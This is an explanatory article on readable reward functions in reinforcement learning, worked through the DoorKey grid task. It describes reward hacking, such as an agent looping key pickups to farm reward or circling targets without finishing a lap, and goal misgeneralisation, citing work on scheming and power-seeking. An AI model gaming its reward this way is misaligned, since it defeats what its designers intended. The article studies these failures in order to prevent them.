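# Symbolic and Programmatic Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning: Can a Readable Objective Be Checked Against Intent?

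## What a reward function is, and what it would mean to read one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. The reward function is the rule that assigns the numbers, and designers use it to express what they want the program to do. According to *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), people usually either design the function by hand or train a neural network to predict how people would rate a piece of behaviour.

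Some researchers instead write or learn the reward in a form meant for people to read, such as a formula, a statement in temporal logic (a formal language for describing the order and timing of events), an automaton, a program or a set of rules. They hope people can compare such a reward with their intentions and catch mistakes before an agent trains on it.

### Agents, policies and returns

The agent is the program that learns, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and chooses an action, after which the environment moves to a new state. The agent chooses actions using its policy, which is usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each available action. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run of the agent. The reward function assigns a number to each step of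 the trajectory or, in some designs, to the whole trajectory.

Training adjusts the policy so as to raise the return, which is the total reward over a trajectory. Most methods discount later rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the first step, r₁ is the reward at the next, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024) gives an example in *Reinforcement Learning*. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that the agent reaches in 15 steps is worth 0.99¹⁵ = 0.86, and the same reward in 17 steps is worth 0.84, so the shorter route is worth more. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts. With γ = 1, in a corridor where the only reward lies at one end, stepping away from the goal is worth as much as stepping towards it, since the agent can always reach it eventually. The discount factor is therefore part of the objective, although designers usually set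 it outside the reward function.

### The DoorKey task

The running example is DoorKey, a small task from MiniGrid, a library of tile worlds that Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues (2023) describe in *Minigrid & Miniworld*. A wall with a locked door divides the grid, a key lies on the agent's side, and a green tile lies beyond the door. The agent sees at most a 7×7 patch of tiles in front of it. Its instruction, according to the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* documentation page, is to "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". Researchers still use DoorKey as a benchmark, and it is one of six MiniGrid tasks in *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025).

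By default, the agent receives no reward until it reaches the green tile, when it receives 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ step limit). If time runs out first, it receives 0. With a limit of 100 steps, reaching the tile at step 20 gives a reward of 0.82, and reaching it at the last step gives 0.10. This is a sparse reward, one that is zero on almost every step. The formula is short and easy to read, and it matches the instruction well, but it is hard to learn from. An agent that starts with random moves has to find the key, carry it to the door, open the door and cross the second room before it receives any positive reward.

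Designers respond with dense rewards, which also give credit for progress. Yu, Ye and Zhuo (2023) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* that different reward functions can encode the same task and that the choice among them can strongly affect the agent's final performance. Much of the complexity in hand-written rewards comes from terms added to help the agent learn, and a reader has to check each one.

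*Programmatic Reward Design by Example* (Zhou and Li, 2021) uses DoorKey to motivate writing rewards as programs. In its method, a person writes the program's structure and an algorithm fits the reward values to demonstrations, which are trajectories recorded from someone who already performs the task well. The paper's program for DoorKey responds to five events. The table lists them with illustrative reward values that a designer might try first.

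| Event | What happens | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up key | The agent lifts the key from the tile in front of it | +2 |
| Drop key | The agent puts the key down | −1 |
| Unlock door | The agent uses the key on the locked door | +3 |
| Close door | The agent shuts the door after opening it | −0.5 |
| Reach goal | The agent steps onto the green tile | +10 |

The Farama Foundation page labels the "drop" action "Unused" in this task, presumably because the mission never requires it. However, Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues give the agent the same seven actions, including "drop", in every MiniGrid environment, and Zhou and Li treat dropping the key as an event the reward has to account for.

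### Neural reward models and symbolic rewards

A neural reward model does the same job as the table without listing any events. Murphy's example is MineCLIP, a model for training agents in the video game Minecraft. It takes the last few frames of play and a goal in plain English, such as shearing a sheep for wool, converts both into lists of numbers, and computes a reward from how closely the two lists match. Its developers trained it on a large collection of videos paired with text. This approach works for goals that would be awkward to define by hand. But if MineCLIP gives too much reward for standing near a sheep, an engineer can't fix the error by editing the line about sheep, because the model has no such line.

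Zhou and Li prefer programs partly because neural rewards are hard to interpret, which makes it difficult to enforce particular correctness conditions on them. Someone with the DoorKey table can require that no reward exceed the one for reaching the goal, and confirm this by looking at five numbers. With a network, they would have to test many situations and could still miss a violation.

The advantage depends on the event names meaning what they appear to mean. Zhou and Li assume that an expert supplies the code that decides when "unlock door" has occurred. That is easy in a simulator, which keeps track of the door. A robot with a camera needs a detector, which may well be a neural network itself.

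### Three things "interpretable" can mean

Zhou and Li write that programs let engineers express sub-goals in a "structured and interpretable way". Their experiments measure how fast agents learn, how many demonstrations the method needs and whether the learned rewards carry over to larger grids, but they do not test human readers. The word "interpretable" is also ambiguous, because it covers at least three abilities a reader might need, and these differ greatly in difficulty.

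The easiest is scoring, which means working out the return of a given trajectory. Suppose that, counting from zero, the agent picks up the key at step 10, unlocks the door at step 20 and reaches the green tile at step 30. With γ = 0.99, the return is 2 × 0.99¹⁰ + 3 × 0.99²⁰ + 10 × 0.99³⁰, or about 11.7. A computer can also score a trajectory under a neural reward, but the table lets a person do it by hand and see how much each event contributed.

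Prediction is harder because the reader has to work out from the rewards alone which behaviour would produce the highest return. In this table, picking up the key gives a reward of 2 and dropping it gives a penalty of only 1, so an agent that repeatedly picks it up and drops it gains 1 every two steps. The loop is easy to miss because the table gives the largest reward for reaching the goal and does penalise dropping the key. If the episode never ended, an agent that started the loop at step 10 and continued indefinitely would collect a discounted return of about 45.9, roughly four times what it would get by doing the task. Zhou and Li describe this loop as the reason that designers cannot choose the reward values arbitrarily.

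DoorKey episodes have a time limit, which changes the prediction. To maximise the table's reward, the agent should spend nearly the whole episode picking up and dropping the key, then step onto the green tile at the last moment. An observer who recorded only whether the agent reached the goal would count this as a success, though the default reward for it would be barely 0.1. A reader who has only the table cannot make this prediction, because the table includes neither the time limit nor the discount factor.

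An agent is reward hacking when it scores highly on the written reward but fails the intended task. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) collects recorded cases that, like the key loop, arose because the designer rewarded a means as well as the end. In one, an agent rewarded for hitting intermediate targets on a lap learned to circle over the same few targets without finishing the lap.

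The DoorKey reward is simple to repair. With a penalty of 2 for dropping the key, the agent no longer gains anything by dropping it and picking it up again, and the best plan is to fetch the key, open the door and walk to the tile. Murphy also recounts a general method. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding extra rewards of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves the best policies unchanged, where s is the state before the step, s′ is the state after it, and Φ (phi) is a number that the designer assigns to each state.

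Suppose Φ is 2 while the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise, including at the end of the episode. The agent then receives 0.99 × 2 = 1.98 for picking up the key, −2 for dropping it, −0.02 for each step spent carrying it, and −2 for a final step with the key in hand. After discounting, these rewards sum to zero over every complete run, however often the agent drops the key. This guarantee is useful, but it makes the reward function harder to understand. Someone who did not know the theorem would probably wonder why the designer penalizes the agent for carrying a key it needs.

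Correctly identifying the behaviour that a reward function favours most doesn't tell a reader what an agent will learn during training. Zhou and Li observe that if the penalty for closing the door is too large, a half-trained agent may learn to avoid the door permanently and so never finish the task, even though finishing it would still earn the most reward.

The most demanding ability is judging whether every high-scoring behaviour is one that people want. Checking only the best behaviour is not enough, because training rarely reaches the exact maximum. Suppose that, with the repaired reward function, the grid represents a building whose door is a fire door that must not stand open. The designer thought closing it was a waste of time and set a penalty of 0.5 for doing so. A reader could score every trajectory correctly and predict the best behaviour exactly without noticing the mistake.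 Finding it requires someone who knows about fire doors to consider what the agent will do.

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks that a system satisfies its specification (an explicit statement of what it should achieve or avoid), from validation, which checks that the specification matches what people want. If engineers proved that a trained agent reaches the green tile within 100 steps from every starting layout, they would have verified it against that requirement, but the agent would still leave the fire door open. Of the three abilities, only the last amounts to validation. Scoring and prediction help with it, since a reader can hardly object to a behaviour they haven't foreseen.

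### The reward in training and the goal of the trained agent

So far, this section has treated the agent as if it simply did whatever scores highest, without separating its role from the designer's. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) distinguishes the designer, who has preferences about what happens, from the agent, which receives a learning signal from the designer. The designer may observe more than the agent. The key loop and the fire door are cases where the reward function fails to capture the designer's preferences.

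A different failure can occur between the reward function and the agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes training as a search for a policy that maximises expected reward. The reward function guides this search, which produces a network that maps observations to actions. The network need not contain anything corresponding to the five rewards. *Scheming AIs* (2023) says that goal-directed models produced by reinforcement learning do not necessarily have reward as their goal, though it says it is natural to expect that they will often learn goals somewhere near the reward.

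*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) gives a formal reason for caution. If an assignment of rewards to states fits the training data, shuffling its values among the states that do not occur in training produces another assignment that fits exactly as well. The training rewards therefore cannot be used to distinguish the two.

If every DoorKey training grid had its green tile in the bottom right corner, an agent that heads for green tiles and an agent that heads for that corner would earn identical returns in every training run. They would behave differently only if the tile were somewhere else. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation for cases where an agent learns the wrong goal from a correct reward. Reading the reward function would not reveal the problem, because both agents trained on the same one.

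The case for readable rewards therefore depends on two questions that need separate evidence. The first is whether the symbolic form helps people foresee what a reward encourages and notice what they would not want. The second is how well people who have inspected the reward can predict what an agent trained on it will do. In DoorKey, good evidence on the first question would be that readers spot the key loop from the reward amounts and the time limit. On the second, it would be that agents trained on the corrected amounts walk to the green tile wherever it is.

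## Choosing a language: weighted sums, temporal logic, automata and programs

Whether a reader notices a loop or a misplaced penalty depends partly on the notation. A designer can write the DoorKey objective as a weighted sum, a statement in temporal logic, a reward machine or a program, but these versions don't reward exactly the same behaviour. The differences are easiest to see with the same numbers throughout: 2 for picking up the key, −2 for dropping it (the repaired penalty), 3 for unlocking the door, −0.5 for closing it and 10 for reaching the green tile.

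### A weighted sum of features

A feature is a number that describes the current step. It may be a measurement, such as the distance to the green tile, or a flag that equals 1 when an event has just happened and 0 otherwise. The reward multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results:

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

For DoorKey, with one flag per event, this becomes:

r = 2·pickup − 2·drop + 3·unlock − 0.5·close + 10·goal

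A weighted sum shows how the designer values each event relative to the others. The penalty for closing the door 20 times equals the reward for reaching the goal, and a reader who finds that absurd knows which weight to change. The return is also easy to calculate. Without discounting, it is the sum of each event's count multiplied by its weight, so a run with one pickup, one unlocking and one arrival has a return of 15. Zhou and Li note that earlier methods for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from demonstrations, assumed linear rewards of this kind.

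The weighted sum does not account for earlier events, so dropping the key still lowers the reward by 2 after the agent has opened the door and no longer needs it. The designer can add a feature for "dropped the key while the door was locked", but this puts part of the rule in the code that computes the feature, where someone reading the weights won't see it. The formula needs one term per feature as long as the features act independently. If pairs of events matter, it may also need a term for each pair, and there are 10 possible pairs for 5 events and 190 for 20. Any programming language can evaluate the sum without special tools.

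Even MiniGrid's default reward depends on the past, because it shrinks with the number of steps taken. For this reason, *Topological Experience Replay* (2022) replaces it with a reward equal to the step limit for reaching the goal and −1 for every other step. This is a weighted sum of two flags. With a limit of 100 steps and no discounting, reaching the goal at step 20 earns 81, reaching it at the last step earns 1, and failing earns −100. The default reward gives 0.82, 0.10 and 0 for the same outcomes.

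Both rewards rank the three outcomes in the same order, but they lead an agent to accept different levels of risk. Suppose an agent can take a safe route that arrives at the last step or a risky one that arrives at step 20 or not at all. The risky route is better under the default reward if it works more than about 12% of the time, but under the replacement it has to work about 56% of the time. Both formulas are short and clear, yet a reader could easily mistake them for the same objective.

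### Temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes a whole run. Its formulas combine basic statements, each true or false at a given step, using "and" (∧), "or" (∨), "not" (¬), "implies" (→) and operators for time.

| Operator | Symbol | True at a given step when | DoorKey example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | G p | p holds at this step and at every later one | G ¬drop: the agent never drops the key |
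| Eventually | F p | p holds at this step or at some later one | F goal: the agent reaches the green tile |
| Until | p U q | q holds now or later, and p holds at every step before that | ¬unlock U pickup: the agent doesn't unlock the door before it picks up the key |

Only "until" is strictly necessary of these operators. "Eventually p" is short for "true until p", and "always p" is short for "not eventually not p".

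Designers express a sequence by nesting. For DoorKey:

F(pickup ∧ F(unlock ∧ F goal))

In temporal logic, the DoorKey task can be written as F(key ∧ F(door ∧ F goal)), where F means "now or at some later time". The agent must pick up the key, then unlock the door, then reach the goal. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, use the two-stage version, F(a₁ ∧ F a₂), to make an agent visit two regions in order. In DoorKey, the wall and the lock already force the order, so F goal alone describes the same successful runs. *Reward Shaping and Action Masking for Compositional Tasks* (2026) accordingly defines success in DoorKey with a single function that checks whether the agent is at the goal.

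If the designer gives a reward of 1 to a run that satisfies the formula and 0 to any other, the key loop disappears, because picking up the key ten times adds no more reward than picking it up once. But a successful run gets the same reward whether it takes 18 steps or 99. The formula also can't express a mild preference against closing the door; the designer can only forbid closing it, with G ¬close, or ignore it.

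Temporal logic makes conditional duties easy to see. If the door is a fire door, the missing requirement is G(open → F closed), meaning that whenever the door is open, it must be closed at some later point. Someone who knows about fire doors might see at once that this is too weak, since an agent could leave the door open for an hour before closing it.

Formulas stay short as requirements accumulate, because each new requirement usually adds a single clause. Readers are likely to misread nested operators, however. F G p means that p eventually becomes true and stays true, while G F p means that p keeps recurring, possibly with long gaps. A patrol robot should satisfy G F for each checkpoint, and it can't satisfy F G for two checkpoints in different places.

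### From true and false to a margin

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same operators to numerical signals. Its basic statements are inequalities, such as "the distance to the wall is at least 0.2 metres". STL also lets the designer attach time limits. The fire-door rule becomes G(open → F[0,5] closed), which requires the door to be closed within five time units of any moment when it is open.

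STL also has a robustness score, which measures how well a run satisfies a formula. According to *Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026), a positive score implies that the run satisfies the formula, and the size of the score reflects how strongly the run satisfies or violates it. An inequality f ≥ b scores f − b, "not" reverses the sign, "and" takes the smaller of two scores, and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the smallest score over time, and "eventually" takes the largest.

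Suppose a real robot does the last part of DoorKey. It must eventually come within 0.5 metres of the centre of the green tile and always stay at least 0.2 metres from the wall. Its sensors give three readings.

| | Reading 1 | Reading 2 | Reading 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to tile (m) | 3.0 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Margin: 0.5 − distance | −2.5 | −0.7 | 0.1 |
| Distance to wall (m) | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
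| Margin: distance − 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.3 |

"Eventually near the tile" scores 0.1, the largest margin in its row, and "always clear of the wall" scores 0.05, the smallest in its row. The score for the whole formula is the smaller of the two, so the robot succeeds with a score of 0.05. If the robot had passed 0.15 metres from the wall at the second reading, the score would have been −0.05.

A single number like this measures how near the robot came to failing. It depends only on the worst moment of the worst-met requirement, so stopping closer to the centre of the tile would not raise it. The choice of units also affects the score, much as weights do in a sum, but less visibly. If the engineer measures the wall margin in centimetres and the tile margin in metres, the wall margin becomes 5 and the overall score rises to 0.1, although the robot has done nothing different.

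The score is also hard to use as a reward because it depends on what the robot has already done, not only on its current state. Two robots in the same place can have different scores if one brushed the wall a minute ago. Bozkurt and colleagues describe two common responses. One gives the learner a record of recent states, which becomes unmanageable for long tasks, and the other restricts designers to a limited part of the logic. They also choose not to maximise the average score, because that can favour a policy that does very well on a few runs but often fails. For instance, a policy that succeeds by 2 metres on half its runs and fails by 0.1 metres on the rest averages 0.95, while one that always succeeds by 0.5 metres averages only 0.5.

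Their paper contains an example of how an error can go unnoticed in this notation. One requirement sends the agent back to a central region between −2 and 2. The printed conditions are x − 2 ≥ 0 and −(x + 2) ≥ 0, which no number can satisfy because x would have to be both at least 2 and at most −2. The description in words gives the right region, and the error may well be confined to the printed text. But a reader can only catch it by working out the inequalities and comparing them with the words.

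Tools for monitoring STL are fairly mature. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) uses the STLRom library, which computes upper and lower bounds on a run's score before the run ends. After the robot's second reading, for example, its final score can't exceed 0.05.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton, which is a diagram of states with arrows between them, that pays a reward as it moves. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define the simple version by the following parts:

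- a finite set of machine states, including a starting state u₀ and possibly some states that end the task;
- a set of named events, such as "unlock door";
- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state when the machine is in state u and σ is the set of events true at this step;
- a reward function δᵣ(u, σ), which gives the payment for that step.

A separate piece of code, the labelling function, determines which events are true. In the general version, each machine state selects a reward function instead of a number, so a robot can also receive, for example, a small penalty at every step for using force.

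The DoorKey machine has three working states and an end state.

| Machine state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no key in hand | Pick up key | u₁ | +2 |
| u₁: key in hand, door locked | Drop key | u₀ | −2 |
| u₁: key in hand, door locked | Unlock door | u₂ | +3 |
| u₂: door unlocked | Close door | u₂ | −0.5 |
| u₂: door unlocked | Reach goal | End | +10 |

Any other event leaves the machine in its current state and gives no reward. The agent can therefore drop the key without penalty once the door is unlocked, which the weighted sum couldn't express without an extra feature. Other designers divide the task in much the same way but assign different rewards. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with AI Planning Models* (2022) gives a DoorKey automaton with a penalty of 0.1 for each step without the key and a reward of 1 for picking it up.

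The table makes loops unusually easy to find. With the original penalty of 1 for dropping the key, going from u₀ to u₁ and back earns 2 − 1 = 1 each time. A reader can trace every cycle in the machine and add up its rewards, and a short script can do the same for a large machine. Any cycle with a positive total is worth checking, though some are intended. One of Toro Icarte and colleagues' tasks gives a simulated robot a reward of 1,000 for each lap between two points, and the designers want it to run as many laps as it can.

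The designer can also fix the key loop by deleting the machine's "drop key" row, so that u₁ means "the agent has picked up the key at least once". The machine then never returns to u₀, so a second pickup earns nothing, whatever the penalties are.

This version shows why the machine state matters to the learner. Two runs can reach the same grid, with the agent in front of the key and the key on its original tile, even if the agent never touched the key in the first run and lifted it and put it back in the second. Picking up the key now earns 2 in the first run and 0 in the second. A reward that depends on history in this way is called non-Markovian. Standard learning algorithms assume Markovian rewards, which depend only on the current state and action.

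The machine restores that property. At step t,

uₜ₊₁ = δᵤ(uₜ, σₜ) and rₜ = δᵣ(uₜ, σₜ)

Since σₜ depends only on the latest step, the past affects the reward only through uₜ. If the agent observes both the machine state and the environment state, it can tell the two runs apart, because the machine is in u₀ in one and u₁ in the other. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, point out that a policy can then act optimally using only these two observations, without a record of the whole run. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, add that ordinary algorithms work unmodified on the combined state.

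### Large machines and their readers

Zhou and Li object that automata are cumbersome to design and hard to understand when large. They don't test this on readers, but counting the states supports their objection. A task with n sub-goals in a fixed order needs n + 1 states. If the agent may complete them in any order, the machine needs a state for every combination of finished sub-goals, or 2ⁿ states. Toro Icarte and colleagues' task of fetching coffee and mail before going to an office takes four states and an end state. Ten errands in any order would take 1,024 states, whereas the equivalent LTL formula is ten "eventually" clauses joined by "and".

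Uncertainty also adds states. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a grid with two keys and two closed doors, which is not much more complicated than DoorKey. The reward machine for this grid has states numbered up to u₇, partly because they record what the agent knows about the remaining key's location.

Gómez Ruiz and colleagues also complain that converting temporal logic into a reward machine typically produces a large automaton, which can obscure the original task. For example, a formula from Bozkurt and colleagues requires the agent to reach a target region eventually and, whenever it leaves after that, to return within one time unit. Most people would probably rather check that sentence than the corresponding automaton, which has five states, a resettable clock, and transitions that split into several branches, all of which must succeed.

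Toro Icarte and colleagues defend automata on different grounds. They argue that somebody has to program the reward anyway, so there is little reason to hide its structure from the learning algorithm. In their method of counterfactual experiences, the algorithm uses this structure after each real step to compute what reward and next machine state would have followed from every other machine state, and it learns from all the results. It couldn't do this with a reward function that only returns numbers. If a DoorKey agent picks up the key again after unlocking the door, it earns nothing, but the algorithm can also learn from the step as if the machine had been in u₀, where the same action earns a reward of 2.

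The gains were large in some experiments. On the lap-running task, agents that used counterfactual experiences completed about nine laps per episode by the end of training. A standard algorithm without them had not found a policy better than random after 30 million steps. A second method, which trains a separate sub-policy for each arrow in the machine, managed about six laps because its agents sprinted to each end without preparing to turn round. That method did best on another task, where the robot only had to run past a series of markers to a distant point.

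*ARM-FM* (Creus Castanver, Mohamed and colleagues, 2025) tests reward machines written by a language model on DoorKey. Across grids of increasing size, agents with the machines earned more reward than agents using the same algorithm alone or with a curiosity bonus. The results average three training runs per setting.

A larger machine also requires more computation during training. Counterfactual experiences require an update for every machine state, and the sub-policy method requires one for every arrow between states. In Toro Icarte and colleagues' Minecraft-like world, training on ten tasks at once took 1.3 minutes with the standard algorithm, 49 minutes with counterfactual experiences and 62 minutes with sub-policies. They note that the extra updates can run in parallel.

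This defence doesn't really answer Zhou and Li, who are worried about whether people can understand the reward. An automaton with a thousand states may help an algorithm greatly and still be too complex for anyone to understand. Toro Icarte and colleagues also state that reward machines don't in general solve the problem of designers forgetting to penalise harmful side effects.

People and algorithms can use different versions of the same objective. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe a proposal in which the designer writes in a preferred language and software translates the result into a reward machine for training. A tool already handles some of these translations, and *Ground-Compose-Reinforce* notes that reward machines can express any LTL formula over finite runs. With this approach, a person checks the original formula and relies on the software to translate it correctly.

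Gómez Ruiz and colleagues instead keep the machines small. They use short STL formulas as the events that trigger transitions, run several machines in parallel, and add up their rewards with a weight for each. Their software, RLRom, works with standard training libraries. The machines and formulas are short, but the reader must again consider how much one reward counts against another, because the weights determine what happens when the machines reward conflicting behavior. The survey by Yu and colleagues describes a third option, a hierarchy in which one machine can call another as a sub-task.

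### Programs that read the history

A reward program takes the trajectory so far and returns the reward for the latest step. Zhou and Li's DoorKey program follows the logic below. The original has blanks that their method fills in, and this version replaces them with the same values as before.

```
reward(history):
    event    = the latest event in history
    unlocked = has "unlock door" already occurred?
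    closings = how many times has "close door" occurred, counting now?

    if event is "reach goal":   return 10
    if event is "unlock door":  return 3
    if event is "close door":   return -0.5 if 0.5 * closings <= 3, else 0
    if event is "pick up key":  return 0 if unlocked, else 2
    if event is "drop key":     return 0 if unlocked, else -2
    otherwise:                  return 0
```

This program matches the reward machine except in the line for closing the door, which stops penalizing the agent once the total penalty would exceed the reward for unlocking it. Zhou and Li use this limit to keep partly trained agents from avoiding the door. With these values, the first six closings each carry a penalty of 0.5, and later ones carry none.

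To apply the same rule, the reward machine must count closings. This requires seven copies of u₂, one for each count from zero to six, and increases the machine from four states to ten. If the designer lowers the penalty to 0.05, the limit becomes 60 closings and the machine needs 64 states, while only one number changes in the program. This is the best case for Zhou and Li's preference for programs. They also show that any automaton can be rewritten as a program with an extra variable for the machine state, so designers lose no expressive power by switching.

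Programs make some consequences harder to see. This program uses the penalty for closing the door both as the amount deducted and in the condition for deducting it. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 2 lowers the most the agent can lose from 3 to 2, because the program then deducts it only once. With a penalty of 4, the condition fails at the first closing and the program never deducts anything. Zhou and Li add a separate constraint intended to keep the penalty mild, but someone reading only the program could easily miss that raising the penalty can reduce the total deducted. A weighted sum can't behave this way, because each weight has only one effect.

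Programs for harder tasks are longer and more intricate. The DoorKey program in the paper has about 15 lines and five blanks. The one for ObstructedMaze, in which the agent finds keys in boxes and moves balls that block doors, has more than 40 lines and 12 blanks. When the agent unlocks a door, this program also cancels the rewards given since the previous unlocking and reassigns credit to the steps that helped, such as opening the box that held the key. Zhou and Li do this because most actions are hard to judge before seeing what they lead to. But it means a reader can't tell what reward a step will end up with from only the part of the run up to that step.

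Designers can write, test and debug such programs with ordinary software tools, which is a considerable practical advantage. However, they cannot trace a program's cycles as they can a machine's, because a program may have no short list of states to trace. The agent also receives no machine state from which to work out how far it has got. Zhou and Li trained agents both with and without a type of neural network that retains information about earlier observations, and reported whichever did better on each task. Scanning the history at every step also takes time, so they had to reorganise the calculation to avoid repeating the slow parts.

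The table below lists common kinds of task, the languages that suit them, and the point in each that most needs a reader's attention.

| Kind of task | Suitable language | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Trading off several quantities at every step, such as speed against energy use | Weighted sum | The ratios between weights, and any rules hidden in the features |
| Reaching goals in order while avoiding something, with no degrees of success | LTL | The nesting of operators, and whether all successes really are equally good |
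| Keeping within numerical limits and deadlines, such as shutting a fire door in time | STL | The units, and which requirement sets the score |
| Passing through a few stages with different rewards in each | Reward machine | The total reward around each cycle |
| Completing many errands in any order | LTL for the reader, translated into a reward machine for the learner | The formula, and the reliability of the translator |
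| Applying rules that depend on counts, running totals or later outcomes | Program | Values that appear in more than one place, and conditions that switch a reward off |

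## Objectives that cannot be expressed or cannot be learned

Some objectives cannot be expressed in a reward language, whatever numbers the designer chooses. Others are easy to write as a formula, but no algorithm can guarantee to learn them from a fixed amount of experience. Software can also turn a correct formula into a wrong reward when translating it for training.

### A rule about two corridors

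Suppose a robot walks back and forth between a north corridor and a south corridor. In each one it can keep left or keep right, and the choice doesn't affect where it goes next. The designer doesn't mind which side the robot uses, as long as it uses the same side in both. Call the four possible policies LL, RR, LR and RL, where the first letter is the side used in the north corridor. The designer wants LL and RR to be optimal and LR and RL to be worse.

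No reward that depends only on the current corridor and the chosen side can achieve this. The return of each policy is its reward in the north plus its reward in the south, each multiplied by the discounted number of visits. Therefore:

G(LL) + G(RR) = G(LR) + G(RL)

Both sides of the equation contain the same four rewards with the same multipliers. If LL and RR both earn the highest possible return, M, then both sides equal 2M. Neither mixed policy can earn more than M, so each must earn exactly M. Training on this reward therefore doesn't discourage an agent from keeping left in one corridor and right in the other.

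*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves this for the mirror-image task, in which the agent must act differently in the two states. The paper gives a similar example on a grid, where the agent may move in any direction but must always move in the same one.

The equation also rules out some less demanding requests. If the designer accepts every policy except RR and wants the other three to earn the same total reward, RR must earn that total too. The designer can exclude RR only by letting the acceptable policies earn different totals, for example by giving a reward of 1 for keeping left in either corridor and 0 for keeping right. LL then earns the most, the mixed policies earn less, and RR earns nothing.

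Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm that takes a complete model of a small environment and a list of acceptable policies. It either returns a reward that makes exactly those policies optimal or reports that none exists. They ran it on random lists, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some lists had no suitable reward, and such lists became more common as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random lists may not resemble what designers want, so the experiment doesn't show how often the problem arises in practice.

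A designer can avoid the problem by choosing one acceptable policy. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, show that an ordinary reward can make any single policy optimal if that policy always takes the same action in the same state. The problem arises when the designer would accept several policies but not a mixture of them.

### What memory repairs

According to *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Abel and colleagues' result applies to rewards that are Markovian with respect to the environment's own states. A reward machine adds its own states. For the corridors, it needs a starting state and two more that record which side the robot used last. It gives a reward of 1 whenever the robot uses the same side again and 0 otherwise. With γ = 0.9, LL and RR each have a discounted return of 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9, while the mixed policies have a return of 0.

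Memory helps here because the missing information is a fact about the past. It doesn't help with another example from Abel and colleagues, where the designer requires a particular action in a state the agent never reaches. Two policies that differ only in that state produce identical trajectories, so they receive the same return under any reward function, with or without memory.

### Several objectives, risk and keeping options open

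Training rarely finds the best policy, so Skalse and Abate apply a stricter test, in which the reward must rank all policies as the designer would. They examine three families of tasks and find that ordinary rewards fail this test for most tasks in each family.

Ordinary rewards cannot express some objectives that combine several goals. Suppose a hospital robot delivers parcels to two wards. One policy delivers 10 parcels to the first ward and none to the second, another does the reverse, and a third delivers 4 to each. A designer who cares most about the worse-served ward prefers the third policy. But if the reward is a weighted sum of deliveries to the two wards, with positive weights a and b, the third policy scores 4(a + b) and the other two average 5(a + b), so at least one of them scores higher. Skalse and Abate prove that if any ordinary reward reproduces the designer's ranking, some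 weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. This result rules out most rankings based on the worst-served objective, on strict priorities, or on meeting a minimum for one objective before improving another.

Attitudes to risk are hard to express for a related reason. Skalse and Abate imagine someone who prefers a guaranteed reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists model this preference with a function that flattens as the amount grows, such as the square root, which scores the guaranteed reward at 2.24 and the gamble at 1.66. But a designer can't make an agent maximise the expected square root of its return by changing the reward for each step. If two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories identically and the discount factor is at least 0.5, their returns can differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. Neither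 changes which gambles are worth taking. The two DoorKey rewards that led to different levels of risk aren't an exception, because MiniGrid's default reward isn't Markovian.

Skalse and Abate's third family, modal tasks, concerns what the agent could do. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". In a building where some doors lock behind the robot, an engineer with a floor plan can list the rooms it could not return from and penalise entering them, but the list would be wrong for another building. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward can express a modal task in any one environment, but no single reward can express it in all of them unless the task is trivial.

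LTL doesn't help with modal tasks, because its formulas describe only what happens. A formula can require the robot to return, but not to keep a return possible. Other temporal logics, such as computation tree logic, can express many requirements of this kind. Researchers have built special learning algorithms for some tasks in each of the three families, so a task that an ordinary reward can't express may still be learnable.

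### No language contains all the others

*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams et al., 2023) compares 17 ways of stating an objective. One counts as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. Reward machines can express everything that Markovian rewards can, and more. Reward machines and LTL can each express tasks that the other cannot.

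| Task | Markovian reward | Reward machine | LTL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use the same side in both corridors | No | Yes | Yes: G left ∨ G right |
| Rank three predictable policies as good, middling and bad | Yes | Yes | No |
| Treat any recurring risk of entering a trap as total failure | No | No | Yes: G ¬trap |

LTL fails on the second task because a formula gives only two grades when both the policy and the environment are free of chance.

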